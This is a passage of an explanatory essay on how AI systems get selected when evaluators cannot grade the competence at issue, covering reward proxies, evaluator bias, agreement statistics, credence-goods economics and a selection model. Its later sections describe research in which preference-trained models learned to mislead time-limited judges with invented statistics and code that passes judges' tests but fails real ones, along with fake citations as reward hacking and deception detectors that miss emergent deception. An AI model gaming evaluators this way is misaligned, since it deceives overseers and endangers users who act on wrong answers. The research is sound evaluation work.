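# How AI models are selected when evaluators cannot reliably score the competence at issue

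## Choosing an AI system whose work the chooser cannot grade

Organisations that build or buy AI systems usually choose among them by comparing scores on samples of each system's work. The evaluator who gives the scores may be a user, a crowd worker, a professional or another AI model. This works well as long as the evaluator can tell good work from bad. But people often use an AI system for work they cannot do themselves, and they may be unable to grade that work either. Selection then favours whatever raises the score, which may not be the competence the chooser wants.

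A clinic might want an AI system to answer its staff's questions about drug interactions. Two products are on the shortlist, and the purchasing committee consists of the practice manager, an accountant and the head of IT. They ask both systems whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can also take fluconazole, a drug for fungal infections. One system produces a reassuring page with neat headings, which concludes that the patient can take both at the usual doses. The other produces two lines explaining that fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the patient could bleed, and that the prescriber should test the patient's clotting and probably lower the warfarin dose.

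The short answer is right, and an expert (someone with training or practice in the task, here a pharmacist) would see that at once. The committee members, however well educated, are laypeople at this task, and they see a thorough answer and a curt one. After marking forty such pairs, they may well have a clear winner, but they still won't know which system is the safer source.

### Where selection happens

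Long before the committee meets, the developer of each product has chosen a training signal, the source of the scores that training is meant to raise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows a language model's first pass over large amounts of text, separates rewards that a program can verify from rewards based on human preference. Lambert describes the preference rewards as largely about style and qualities that are hard to quantify. During training, the scores come from programs, human annotators or other AI models.

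Training produces many candidate versions of a model, and the developer's engineers choose among them using fixed sets of questions, AI graders, and user trials. Huyen's 2025 article for software practitioners, *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, distinguishes two kinds of user trial. In an A/B test, each user sees the output of one candidate at a time. In a comparative evaluation, the user sees two answers side by side and picks one, as ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to do. Most of those users are presumably not experts in the subject they asked about.

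The developer's managers normally decide whether to release a version. They rely more on summaries of these scores than on the answers themselves, so any errors in the scores also affect their decision.

The buyer then chooses among products. Huyen writes that many people settle for word of mouth or a "vibe check", a quick look over some outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) notes that evaluations often leave out domain experts because reviewing outputs takes their time and costs money, and that mostly developers use the existing evaluation tools. The buyer can choose only from what the earlier stages let through. If annotators at both companies rewarded a reassuring tone, both products on the clinic's shortlist may have it, and in that case the committee cannot avoid it by choosing carefully between them.

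### Which work a chooser can check

This matters less for tasks where a machine can check the result. Huyen gives the example of a function that should return the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If it returns anything other than 5 for 15 and 20, it is wrong. A program can also verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. But a function that always returned 5 would pass the test on 15 and 20, so a weak set of tests, like an evaluator who cannot grade the work, can pass work that only looks good.

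Other tasks can be graded reliably if someone with the right knowledge takes the time. A pharmacist can look up the warfarin answer in a few minutes. A book summary is harder to check. Anyone can reject gibberish, but Huyen points out that an evaluator may have to read the book before judging a coherent summary. For tasks like these, the practical question is whether the chooser will get the checking done.

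For a third group of tasks, the result comes late or never. Examples are a hospital's ten-year staffing plan, a proposed direction for a research programme and an argument in ethics. An expert can give an opinion on them today, but there may be nothing to check that opinion against until long after the purchase, and perhaps never for the ethical argument.

### How evaluators go wrong

Random error is the mildest failure. An evaluator who is tired or misreads a line may score the worse answer higher. Other evaluators make mistakes on different items and in different directions, so averaging many verdicts removes most of the error.

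Shared bias is an error that many evaluators make in the same direction. The most important one here is a bias toward superficial features that raise a score without improving the work, such as length, confidence, formatting, and flattery. If 60 in 100 laypeople prefer the long, reassuring answer about warfarin, asking 10,000 laypeople will measure that preference more precisely but won't correct the bias.

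Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as a good answer. A receptionist may want one she can read out to a patient, while a pharmacist wants the mechanism and the dose adjustment. Both may apply their standards correctly and still rank two products in opposite orders. Greater skill does not resolve this disagreement, and an average across the two groups depends mainly on how many of each the organiser invited.

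In practice, random error, shared bias and disagreement over standards can occur together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous across annotators. A score alone does not show which of these problems affected it, and each needs a different remedy. Random error calls for more evaluators, and shared bias calls for better-informed evaluators or a different method. Where people disagree over standards, someone has to decide whose standard should count.

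### From verdicts to training

Most human verdicts on AI output are pairwise comparisons, in which a person judges which of two outputs is better. Liu and colleagues use an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The dataset marks the second answer as preferred but includes no reason. An annotator who follows South African politics would choose it for the name, while one who does not might choose it because it is longer and sounds careful. Both would choose the right answer here, but if the names were swapped, only the first annotator would still do so.

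Preference training uses such verdicts to train a model to produce outputs that evaluators, or a model of them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, collects comparisons of its answers, and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is a second model that assigns each answer a number, r. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties those numbers to the votes:

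P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when one leads by 1, and about 88% when it leads by 2. The developer fits the reward model by finding the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable, then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher rewards.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The number r represents whatever influenced the votes, so Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A model can drift toward answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. This penalty limits the drift but does not correct its direction.

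Comparing two answers spares an evaluator from writing one, but she still has to see the difference that matters. The standard defence of comparisons is that judging is easier than producing. Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and Huyen reports a claim by the developers of Meta's Llama 2 model that annotators can still give useful comparisons of writing better than any they could produce. That is plausible for prose, where a reader can feel the difference. Huyen also describes a harder case, in which a user asks a maths question because she does not know the answer, and the system shows her two different answers and prompts her to say which she prefers.

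A rubric is a list of written criteria, with points, that an evaluator uses to score an output. For the warfarin question, it might give three points for naming the risk of bleeding and two for advising a clotting test, and deduct three for telling the patient to carry on as usual. With that list, even the accountant could grade both answers properly, because whoever wrote it supplied the expertise. If the committee had written its own rubric without that expertise, it might well have awarded points for clear headings. Rubrics used in training also depend on expertise from elsewhere. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses them as a training signal for questions in medicine and science. AI models write the criteria from reference answers that stand in for expert supervision, and the quality of the rubrics depends on the quality of those answers.

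A model judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models, with or without a rubric. It can take seconds to grade a summary that would take a person hours. Huyen lists known weaknesses, including different scores for the same input on two runs and a tendency to favour its own answers, the first answer in a pair, or the longer one. Running the same judge many times helps with the inconsistency, which is random error, but not with the favouritism, which is bias. Huyen leaves open whether a weaker model can usefully judge a stronger one. Some people argue that it can, because anyone can have an opinion about a song without being able to write one, but judging an answer about a drug interaction requires knowledge that judging a song does not.

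### What agreement among evaluators means

When researchers have no independent way to check answers, they commonly rely on inter-rater agreement, which is how often evaluators give the same verdict on the same item. The raw percentage is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers mark 100 drug answers as safe or dangerous. Both mark the same 88 safe and the same 2 dangerous, and they disagree on the other 10, with each reviewer marking five of those safe. They agree on 90% of the answers, but on only 2 of the 12 that at least one of them marked dangerous. Each marked 93 answers safe, and two people assigning verdicts at random at that rate would agree on about 87% (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07).

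Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In an article on rater reliability in health research, McHugh warns that kappa can overcorrect for chance because it treats the raters as if they guessed independently on every item, and advises researchers to compute both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

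For scores on a scale, such as marks out of ten, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the items, calculated as true variance divided by the sum of true variance and error variance. If true variance and error variance are equal, the ICC is 0.5. The ICC has ten forms, and the choice of form affects the result. An ICC for the average of several evaluators is generally higher than one for a single evaluator, and a form that measures only consistency does not penalize an evaluator who always marks two points too high.

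*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the usual verbal labels for kappa. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives a common set for the ICC.

| Value near | Kappa, Landis and Koch | Kappa, McHugh | ICC, Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | slight (poor if below 0) | inadequate | poor |
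| 0.4 | border of fair and moderate | inadequate | poor |
| 0.8 | border of substantial and almost perfect | above the 0.60 minimum | good |

Readers can disagree about whether a kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" or grounds for little confidence. Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary", and Koo and Li stress that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability. Koo and Li also note that the ICC can be low because the items are too similar, which could happen when a developer compares two slightly different versions of one model.

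Evaluators can agree and still be wrong. Three committee members who are all misled by the same neat headings can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Low agreement points to random error or different standards. Asking each evaluator to mark the same items again some weeks later helps to tell which, because evaluators with firm but different standards will give the same marks again. Neither measure reveals a bias that all the evaluators share. Detecting one requires comparing their marks with correct answers established independently of them.

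### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate what selection will yield, and when adding evaluators stops helping, if they assume evaluators err in a particular way. To learn how large real evaluators' errors are, they need other evidence. They can measure these errors most directly in experiments where they withhold a known correct answer and count how often the evaluator picks the wrong output. Such experiments can also test evaluators who are given tools, critiques or opposing arguments. However, they require questions whose answers somebody already knows, so they tend to use questions that resemble an exam.

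Having experts and laypeople judge the same outputs shows how the results depend on who evaluates them. A gap between the two groups is evidence of lay error only to the extent that there is independent reason to trust the experts. Studies of agreement among experts help establish how far to trust them, since the judgment of whichever specialist a clinic hires is worth less if specialists contradict one another. Public rankings record what large numbers of self-selected users prefer, on questions those users chose.

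Developers' accounts can reveal which scores decided a release, but only as far as the company chooses to disclose this. Surveys and audits of buyers show who sat on the selection committee and what evidence they asked for, which is often easier to find out than whether they chose well. The record of research, mathematics and philosophy bears on whether an expert's verdict can serve as the standard.

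## What theory says about selection by a weak judge

### What a buyer cannot pay for

The clinic's committee could double its budget and still not know which product gives safer answers about drugs. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), John Wentworth, a former data scientist, argues more generally that buyers can pay for expertise only if they can tell who has it from who claims to have it, and that otherwise extra money just pays for more claims.

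His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer immunised his wife and children by giving them cowpox, a milder disease. The king could have paid for almost any treatment, but humoral physicians, faith healers and many others also offered protection, and he had no way to tell that the farmer's method was the one that worked.

In a second essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020), Wentworth compares the rich buyer to a chemist who makes ammonia from tons of nitrogen and a few grams of hydrogen. More nitrogen makes no difference, because hydrogen limits the reaction. One reader replied that the essay mixes two claims. The weak one is that things money can't buy may come to limit what a rich person achieves. The strong one is that, above some level of wealth, knowledge is the usual or only limit. Only the weak claim is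 at issue in choosing an AI system, and it is hard to dispute.

Wentworth also concludes that people must understand things for themselves, but his own example doesn't quite support that. Without understanding immunity, the king could have ordered his doctors to give cowpox to half the people in some villages and count who caught smallpox, which a layperson can do. He would still have needed to know how to run a fair trial and which remedies were worth testing. The argument is strongest where nobody can count the outcome, and where judging work is not much easier than doing it. The section on research, mathematics and philosophy discusses how the difficulty of judging compares with that of doing.

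### How sellers respond

Wentworth's buyer faces a fixed set of claimants, but in a market, sellers also adapt to what buyers can see. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes one consequence, with used cars as the example. Buyers can't observe the quality of a particular car, so all cars sell at one price, which reflects average quality. If better cars cost their sellers more, sellers of the best cars lose money at that price and leave. Average quality then falls, so the price falls too, and sellers of the next-best cars leave.

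Suppose three AI products are worth 100, 60 and 20 to a clinic and cost their vendors 80, 45 and 15 to supply. A clinic that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 60, so the best vendor withdraws. The remaining two are worth 40 on average, so the second vendor also withdraws, and the clinic ends up with the worst product. If the clinic could have recognised the better two, it could have bought either at a price that suited both sides.

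This predicts that AI sellers will cut anything that costs money and that buyers can't see, such as having pharmacists check the answers. But one of Akerlof's assumptions fits AI poorly. His good sellers leave the market because they lose money on each sale, whereas much of the cost of a better AI model comes before the first sale. A vendor that already has the better model may well keep selling it at the average price. The harm would come later, when the vendor decides whether the next improvement is worth paying for.

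Akerlof's buyer learns the quality of her car after driving it for a while, so warranties and reputation can reduce the problem somewhat. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality the buyer may never learn, even afterward. The term extended an existing classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate with everyday purchases in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Clothes are search goods, because a buyer can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because she learns its quality by drinking it. Repairs and medical treatment are credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, so the driver never learns whether she needed them.

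The warfarin answer is a credence good too. If the clinic follows the reassuring advice and the patient doesn't bleed, nobody discovers that the advice was wrong, and if she does bleed, she might have bled anyway. The committee can more easily judge the tone of the answers, which it sees in a demonstration, and outages, which it learns about within a month or two. The theory predicts that vendors will compete harder on tone and preventing outages than on getting the drug advice right.

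The theory also predicts particular kinds of cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe customers who worry, even after paying the bill, that they paid for a service nobody provided or received a treatment they didn't need. An AI vendor could bill for its most capable model but answer some questions with a cheaper one, or sell a clinic a far more expensive system than the clinic's questions require. These predictions concern incentives and don't establish that any vendor behaves this way.

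Competition helps the buyer more in a more recent model. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) assumes a fixed price, identical sellers who choose their quality, and a buyer who sees a noisy signal of each product's quality. In the equilibrium that is best for the buyer, she takes the product with the highest signal, sometimes only if that signal meets a minimum. All the active sellers choose the same quality, so she can't use the signals to find a better product among theirs. Her rule still gives sellers a reason to maintain quality, because a seller who cut it would be less likely to produce the highest signal.

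The effect of an extra seller depends on how strong competition already is. If there are many sellers or the signals are accurate, another seller raises quality. With moderate competition, quality stays at the level where the buyer is indifferent between buying and not buying, but she can accept a lower signal, so more sales occur. Wolitzky calls this the trust effect.

If the signals are too noisy, however, nobody trades, no matter how many sellers there are. The exact condition for trade is that, at the lowest quality the buyer would accept, a small improvement raises the likelihood of the best signal, in proportional terms, by more than the seller's marginal cost divided by its profit per sale. The model assumes that sellers can improve their signals only by improving quality. An AI vendor can also improve its signals with headings and a confident tone, so vendors may compete for the top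 signal that way.

### Judging the expert instead of the answer

A buyer who can't judge the work can try to judge whoever produced it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson can make a justified choice between two experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert. He calls this the novice/expert problem and traces it to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman starts with a juror who did not see the crime. She cannot check two eyewitnesses' accounts against her own memory, but she can find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

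Goldman proposes five sources of evidence about experts: how well they argue, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, finds that each fails in the disputes where laypeople most need it. His objections also apply to AI systems, though some apply better than others.

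The committee could compare arguments by asking each system to criticise the other's answer about warfarin and then to reply. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. AI makes this problem worse if preference training teaches models to sound convincing, and the next section gives evidence that it does. The committee can also ask one system to defend both answers. If it defends both equally well, its skill in argument does not show which answer is right.

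Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they have copied one another. Levy adds that scientists constantly and properly rely on each other, so only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Different AI systems' answers are far from independent, because developers train the systems on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's outputs, so five systems that all approve the usual dose of warfarin may be making the same mistake.

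Someone who relies on an assessor's ratings, which for AI means certificates, test scores and published rankings, still has to judge how good the assessor is at judging. Levy makes this point, and so does Justin Shovelain in *Evaluating expertise* (2020). If two rankings put the clinic's products in opposite orders, the committee has to decide which ranking to trust.

Evidence about interests can't help the committee choose between the two vendors, since both want the sale. It is more useful for judging the people who report on the products, because the committee can at least ask who paid for an evaluation. But Levy observes that in long disputes each side accuses the other of corrupt incentives, and it takes expertise to tell whose incentives distort more.

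The most promising source for AI is the track record. A pharmacist might refuse to sit a test of 300 old cases before the clinic hires her, but both AI systems can answer all 300 in an afternoon. Levy points out that someone with no idea how ChatGPT works can still tell when it has broken down, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But fluent wrong answers look like the system working as designed. To catch those, the committee needs an expert to write an answer key for the 300 cases.

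Even then the record may mislead, because the vendor may have trained its model on the same cases or changed the model since the test. The record may also reflect luck. A reader of Shovelain's essay remarks that if millions of people play the stock market and 29 get rich, one has to consider the millions before crediting the 29 with skill. Likewise, one has to consider how many AI products were tested before crediting the top scorer with skill.

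Where no record exists, Shovelain suggests looking at what makes an expert accurate, including the amount and quality of feedback they have had on the topic. A model that learned programming from tests that failed when the code was wrong had better feedback than one that learned about drugs from the approval of crowd workers. A buyer could ask an AI vendor about this feedback, but a layperson would mostly have to take the vendor's word for how the training went.

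Levy concludes that philosophers should give up trying to solve the novice/expert problem. Philosophers call an expert who judges questions outside her own field an epistemic trespasser, and her verdicts there are unreliable. A layperson who decides between rival experts is doing the same thing with less training. Levy grants that people use Goldman's criteria, but says they use them to extend trust they already have. Checking credentials, for example, leads someone who trusts universities to trust a professor and someone who trusts a crank institute to trust the winner of its prize. Levy would rather make the visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did for commerce once buyers and sellers no longer knew each other.

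Levy's argument is persuasive for the disputes he has in mind, such as the one over climate change, where one side works hard to imitate expertise. Choosing an AI system can be easier, because the clinic probably has a pharmacist it already trusts and can ask her to mark the answers. Levy accepts using the criteria to extend existing trust in this way. His own remedy doesn't fully escape the problem either, because a body that certifies AI systems must judge them, and someone must judge the body. Levy also warns against giving too much power to governments or corporations. Still, a certifier can hire specialists whom a single clinic couldn't afford, and can do the checking once for many buyers.

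### An experiment on choosing advisers

In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues tested how well people choose between advisers when they see only the advice. The participants were 272 students at two British universities, more than a third of them economics students. Each answered eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy and saw the answers of two computerised advisers, labelled X and M. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least 70% of a sample of academic economists chose it.

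One adviser, the Expert, had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly (70% in a few sessions). The other, the Charlatan, always gave the answer most popular among laypeople in a pilot study in Greece, which was correct on six of the eleven questions. Participants knew how accurate each type of adviser was, but not whether X or M was the Expert. They first chose one adviser to answer all eleven questions for them, and in most sessions earned money for each correct answer. They then went through the questions again, learned the correct answer after each one, and could switch adviser at any time.

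In the first experiment, only 15% of the 69 participants initially chose the Expert. Choosing the less accurate adviser can be reasonable. Someone who knows only that one adviser is more accurate, and who thinks her own answers are better than guesses, should pick the adviser who agrees with her more often. For most participants this was the Charlatan, whose answers were chosen for their popularity.

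The second experiment removed that excuse. The researchers told 203 participants how the Charlatan worked, including that the popular answers had attracted 63% of the pilot group on average, and gave them examples and a quiz to check that they understood. A participant who answers 47% of questions correctly, the average in the first experiment, should expect to agree with the Expert on about 43%:

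0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 / 3 ≈ 0.43

The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions where both happen to pick the same one of three wrong options. She should expect to agree with the Charlatan on 63% of questions, so the adviser who agrees with her less is probably the Expert. Only 28% chose the Expert, and the difference from the first experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

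Overconfidence can lead even a careful reasoner to choose the Charlatan, because someone who thinks she got most answers right will expect the Expert to agree with her. The paper puts the threshold for this choice at a believed accuracy of 60%, although its formula gives about 73%. People who chose the Charlatan had fewer correct answers than those who chose the Expert (4.7 against 5.4), but believed they had almost as many (5.8 against 6.0). They were also more confident that they had picked the better adviser.

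Feedback helped slowly. After learning the correct answers to all eleven questions, 46% of participants in the first experiment and 52% in the second chose the Expert. The researchers' models of rational learning predicted 70 to 75%. These predictions are below 100% partly because, in some sessions, the Charlatan did at least as well as the Expert by chance. A much simpler model, in which participants count each adviser's correct answers and add a personal bonus for the adviser they chose first, predicted about 84% of their choices, against 51% and 56% for the two rational models. About half the participants gave their first choice little extra weight and soon moved to the adviser with the better record, while a few stuck with their first choice to the end.

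The participants were students choosing advisers on economic policy, where people hold firm views, and they had no reputations or credentials to go on. A committee might be less attached to its opinions about drug interactions. But the participants were told the correct answer every time, within minutes, and few buyers of AI systems get comparable feedback. The Charlatan also resembles an AI system that has learned to give whatever answers its evaluators already believe.

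### A model of selection

Neither the philosophy nor the experiment says how much quality a weak judge loses. A simple model can put numbers on it. Let each candidate system have quality Q, which is the competence at issue, and appearance A. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 across candidates, and they are independent of each other. The judge gives a score

S = wQ + bA + e

where w is the weight she gives to quality, b the weight she gives to appearance, and e a random error with standard deviation s. The variance of the score is w² + b² + s², and its covariance with quality is w, so

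corr(S, Q) = w / √(w² + b² + s²)

If Q, A and e all follow normal distributions, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality of corr(S, Q) × z. The best score among n candidates lies, on average, as far above the mean as the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 standard deviations for n = 10. The chosen system therefore has

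expected quality = corr(S, Q) × 1.54

A perfect judge choosing among ten candidates would gain 1.54 standard deviations of quality over a random pick. The table shows three weaker judges choosing from the same number of candidates. The weights are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Judge | w | b | s | Quality gained | Appearance gained | Quality gained if the spread of A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
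| One layperson | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Unlimited lay crowd | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.37 |
| One expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 1.03 |

Even the single layperson does better than chance. Wentworth's king corresponds to w = 0, where selection adds nothing. A judge who can see a little of the quality still gains some of it through selection, but inefficiently.

Averaging the scores of k laypeople divides the variance of the random error by k but leaves w and b unchanged. Ten laypeople gain 0.62 in quality and a hundred gain 0.68. Their shared bias toward appearance keeps the gain from passing 0.69 however many are added, so no lay crowd with these weights can match one expert. The crowd also gains twice as much in appearance as in quality, because it gives appearance twice the weight. Adding a second expert does help, raising the gain to 1.23 if the two experts'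 errors are independent.

A longer shortlist helps every judge but doesn't change these proportions. With 100 candidates, the largest draw averages 2.51, and the lay crowd gains 1.12 in quality and 2.24 in appearance.

The last column shows what happens when sellers tune their products to the judge. Equal improvements in appearance would leave the ranking unchanged, but some sellers will work on it harder than others, so appearance will vary more between products. When the spread in appearance doubles, the crowd's gain in quality falls from 0.69 to 0.37, about the same as one layperson's gain before. The expert's gain falls only from 1.07 to 1.03, because she gives appearance so little weight.

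The weights also show why vendors would do this. An extra unit of appearance raises the lay crowd's score by 0.6, and an extra unit of quality by 0.3. A vendor who wants the top score should therefore spend on quality only if a unit of it costs less than half as much as a unit of appearance. When the expert scores, quality is worth buying as long as it costs less than four times as much as appearance. A developer who trains a model on lay verdicts faces the same trade-off at every training step.

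### Where the model fails

Quality and appearance may be correlated. A vendor that checks its drug answers carefully may also lay them out carefully, in which case neat headings are evidence of quality. If the correlation between Q and A is ρ, the covariance of the score with quality becomes w + bρ, and the variance of the score increases by 2wbρ. At ρ = 0.5, the lay crowd gains 1.16 and the single expert 1.14, so the clinic could avoid paying for the expert. At ρ = −0.5, which might hold if work on tone comes at the expense of accuracy, the crowd gains nothing and the expert still gains 1.00. With a stronger negative correlation, the crowd's favourite is on average worse than a random pick. Tuning to the judge could itself lower ρ by teaching poor systems to look careful.

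Experts can also share a bias. Pharmacists who trained on the same outdated guideline would make the same mistake, which can be represented by adding another independent term, cC, to their scores. An unlimited panel of experts with the weights in the table gains 1.49. If the experts also give a weight of 0.6 to whether an answer follows the old guideline, the panel gains only 1.21, and adding more experts with the same training won't increase that gain.

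Finally, the model describes a single choice, but real buyers can learn from what they bought. If a lay committee learned to give quality a weight of 0.6 and appearance 0.3, its gain would rise from 0.38 to 0.77. Its members would first have to find out which answers had been wrong, and with drug advice they may never find out. The adviser experiment suggests that they would adjust these weights slowly even if someone told them.

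## Experiments in which the right answer is known but the judge cannot see it

The selection model used invented weights, but experimenters can measure how often real judges are wrong by withholding the answer key from them. They usually limit the judges' time or knowledge, for example by giving them three minutes to check a claim about a long story.

A judge can err by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. A clinic should worry more about the second error, because its staff may act on the answer. If 40 of 100 answers about drugs are wrong and the committee accepts 18 of those 40, it has accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with about 50% if it had tossed a coin for each.

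### Preference training and wrong answers that pass

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used this design to test whether preference training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used small versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, which are far weaker than anything a clinic would buy today, so the percentages below are out of date, but the design is still worth examining in detail.

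In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, the correct one and the wrong one that human readers chose most often. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The answer key came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

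The reading judges were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per question. The programming judges were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. The researchers had recruited 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped the careless ones, including people who simply agreed with the model. They also paid more for correct verdicts. These judges were better than a typical crowd, and the programmers were practised at the task, so they were limited mainly by time.

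Each model first learned to imitate sample answers and then went through preference training. There were three training runs, two for reading and one for programming. One reading run used a reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. The other used a reward model trained on human verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. Too few human verdicts existed for programming, so the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. This was similar to how the judges had checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the judges' own verdicts and 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

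The judges then assessed 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Training run | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
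| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions. After the task-specific run, the reading judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual judges, depending on the run, so a few gullible judges can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

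Wen and colleagues also examined how wrong answers got past the judges. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained one did so clumsily and sometimes argued for one option before concluding in favour of the other. The trained one made up plausible statistics and argued consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but its clear layout let judges find the mistake.

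A control run replaced the flawed rewards with the answer key, rewarding the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness rose, and the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the flawed rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model was not rewarded for good explanations, so its explanations were poor and judges often marked themselves unsure. A developer comparing the models by human approval would therefore have leaned toward those trained on the flawed rewards, although the others had learned more.

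### The dispute over that experiment

While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The reading model therefore mostly couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When they repeated the training, the reading model came to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

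They then repaired the general-reward run by using a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving it and the reward model the full passage, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, which had been the sign of a model exploiting its reward. The missing text explains why the original model learned so little, but another change must explain why the exploitation stopped.

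This was one of three runs, and the critics didn't repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect in that task, so the programming result is the more reliable one.

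The original team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. One reader answered that the paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and that other researchers had cited it on that understanding.

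The critics are right that the reading results don't show what ordinary preference training does to a capable model. Their repaired run suggests that when both the model and the reward have access to the truth, being right is the easier way to earn reward. But the broken run is closer to the situation of someone choosing a model without being able to grade its answers. The reward model had no access to the passage, so it gave correctness almost no weight, and the model learned to persuade. For the warfarin question, the people who compared answers during training were in the same position as that reward model unless they looked up the drug interaction.

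The critics also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial products that learned from users' reactions, as distinct from paid annotators' verdicts. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which calls Wen and colleagues' work the closest earlier result, makes a similar point about references. Nobody can tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is without checking the source, and preference training usually skips that step because it is expensive.

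Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector that reads a model's internal activity could find deception without relying on the judge. It was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. A detector that works on planted faults may therefore miss faults that arise by accident.

### Helping a non-expert reach an expert's verdict

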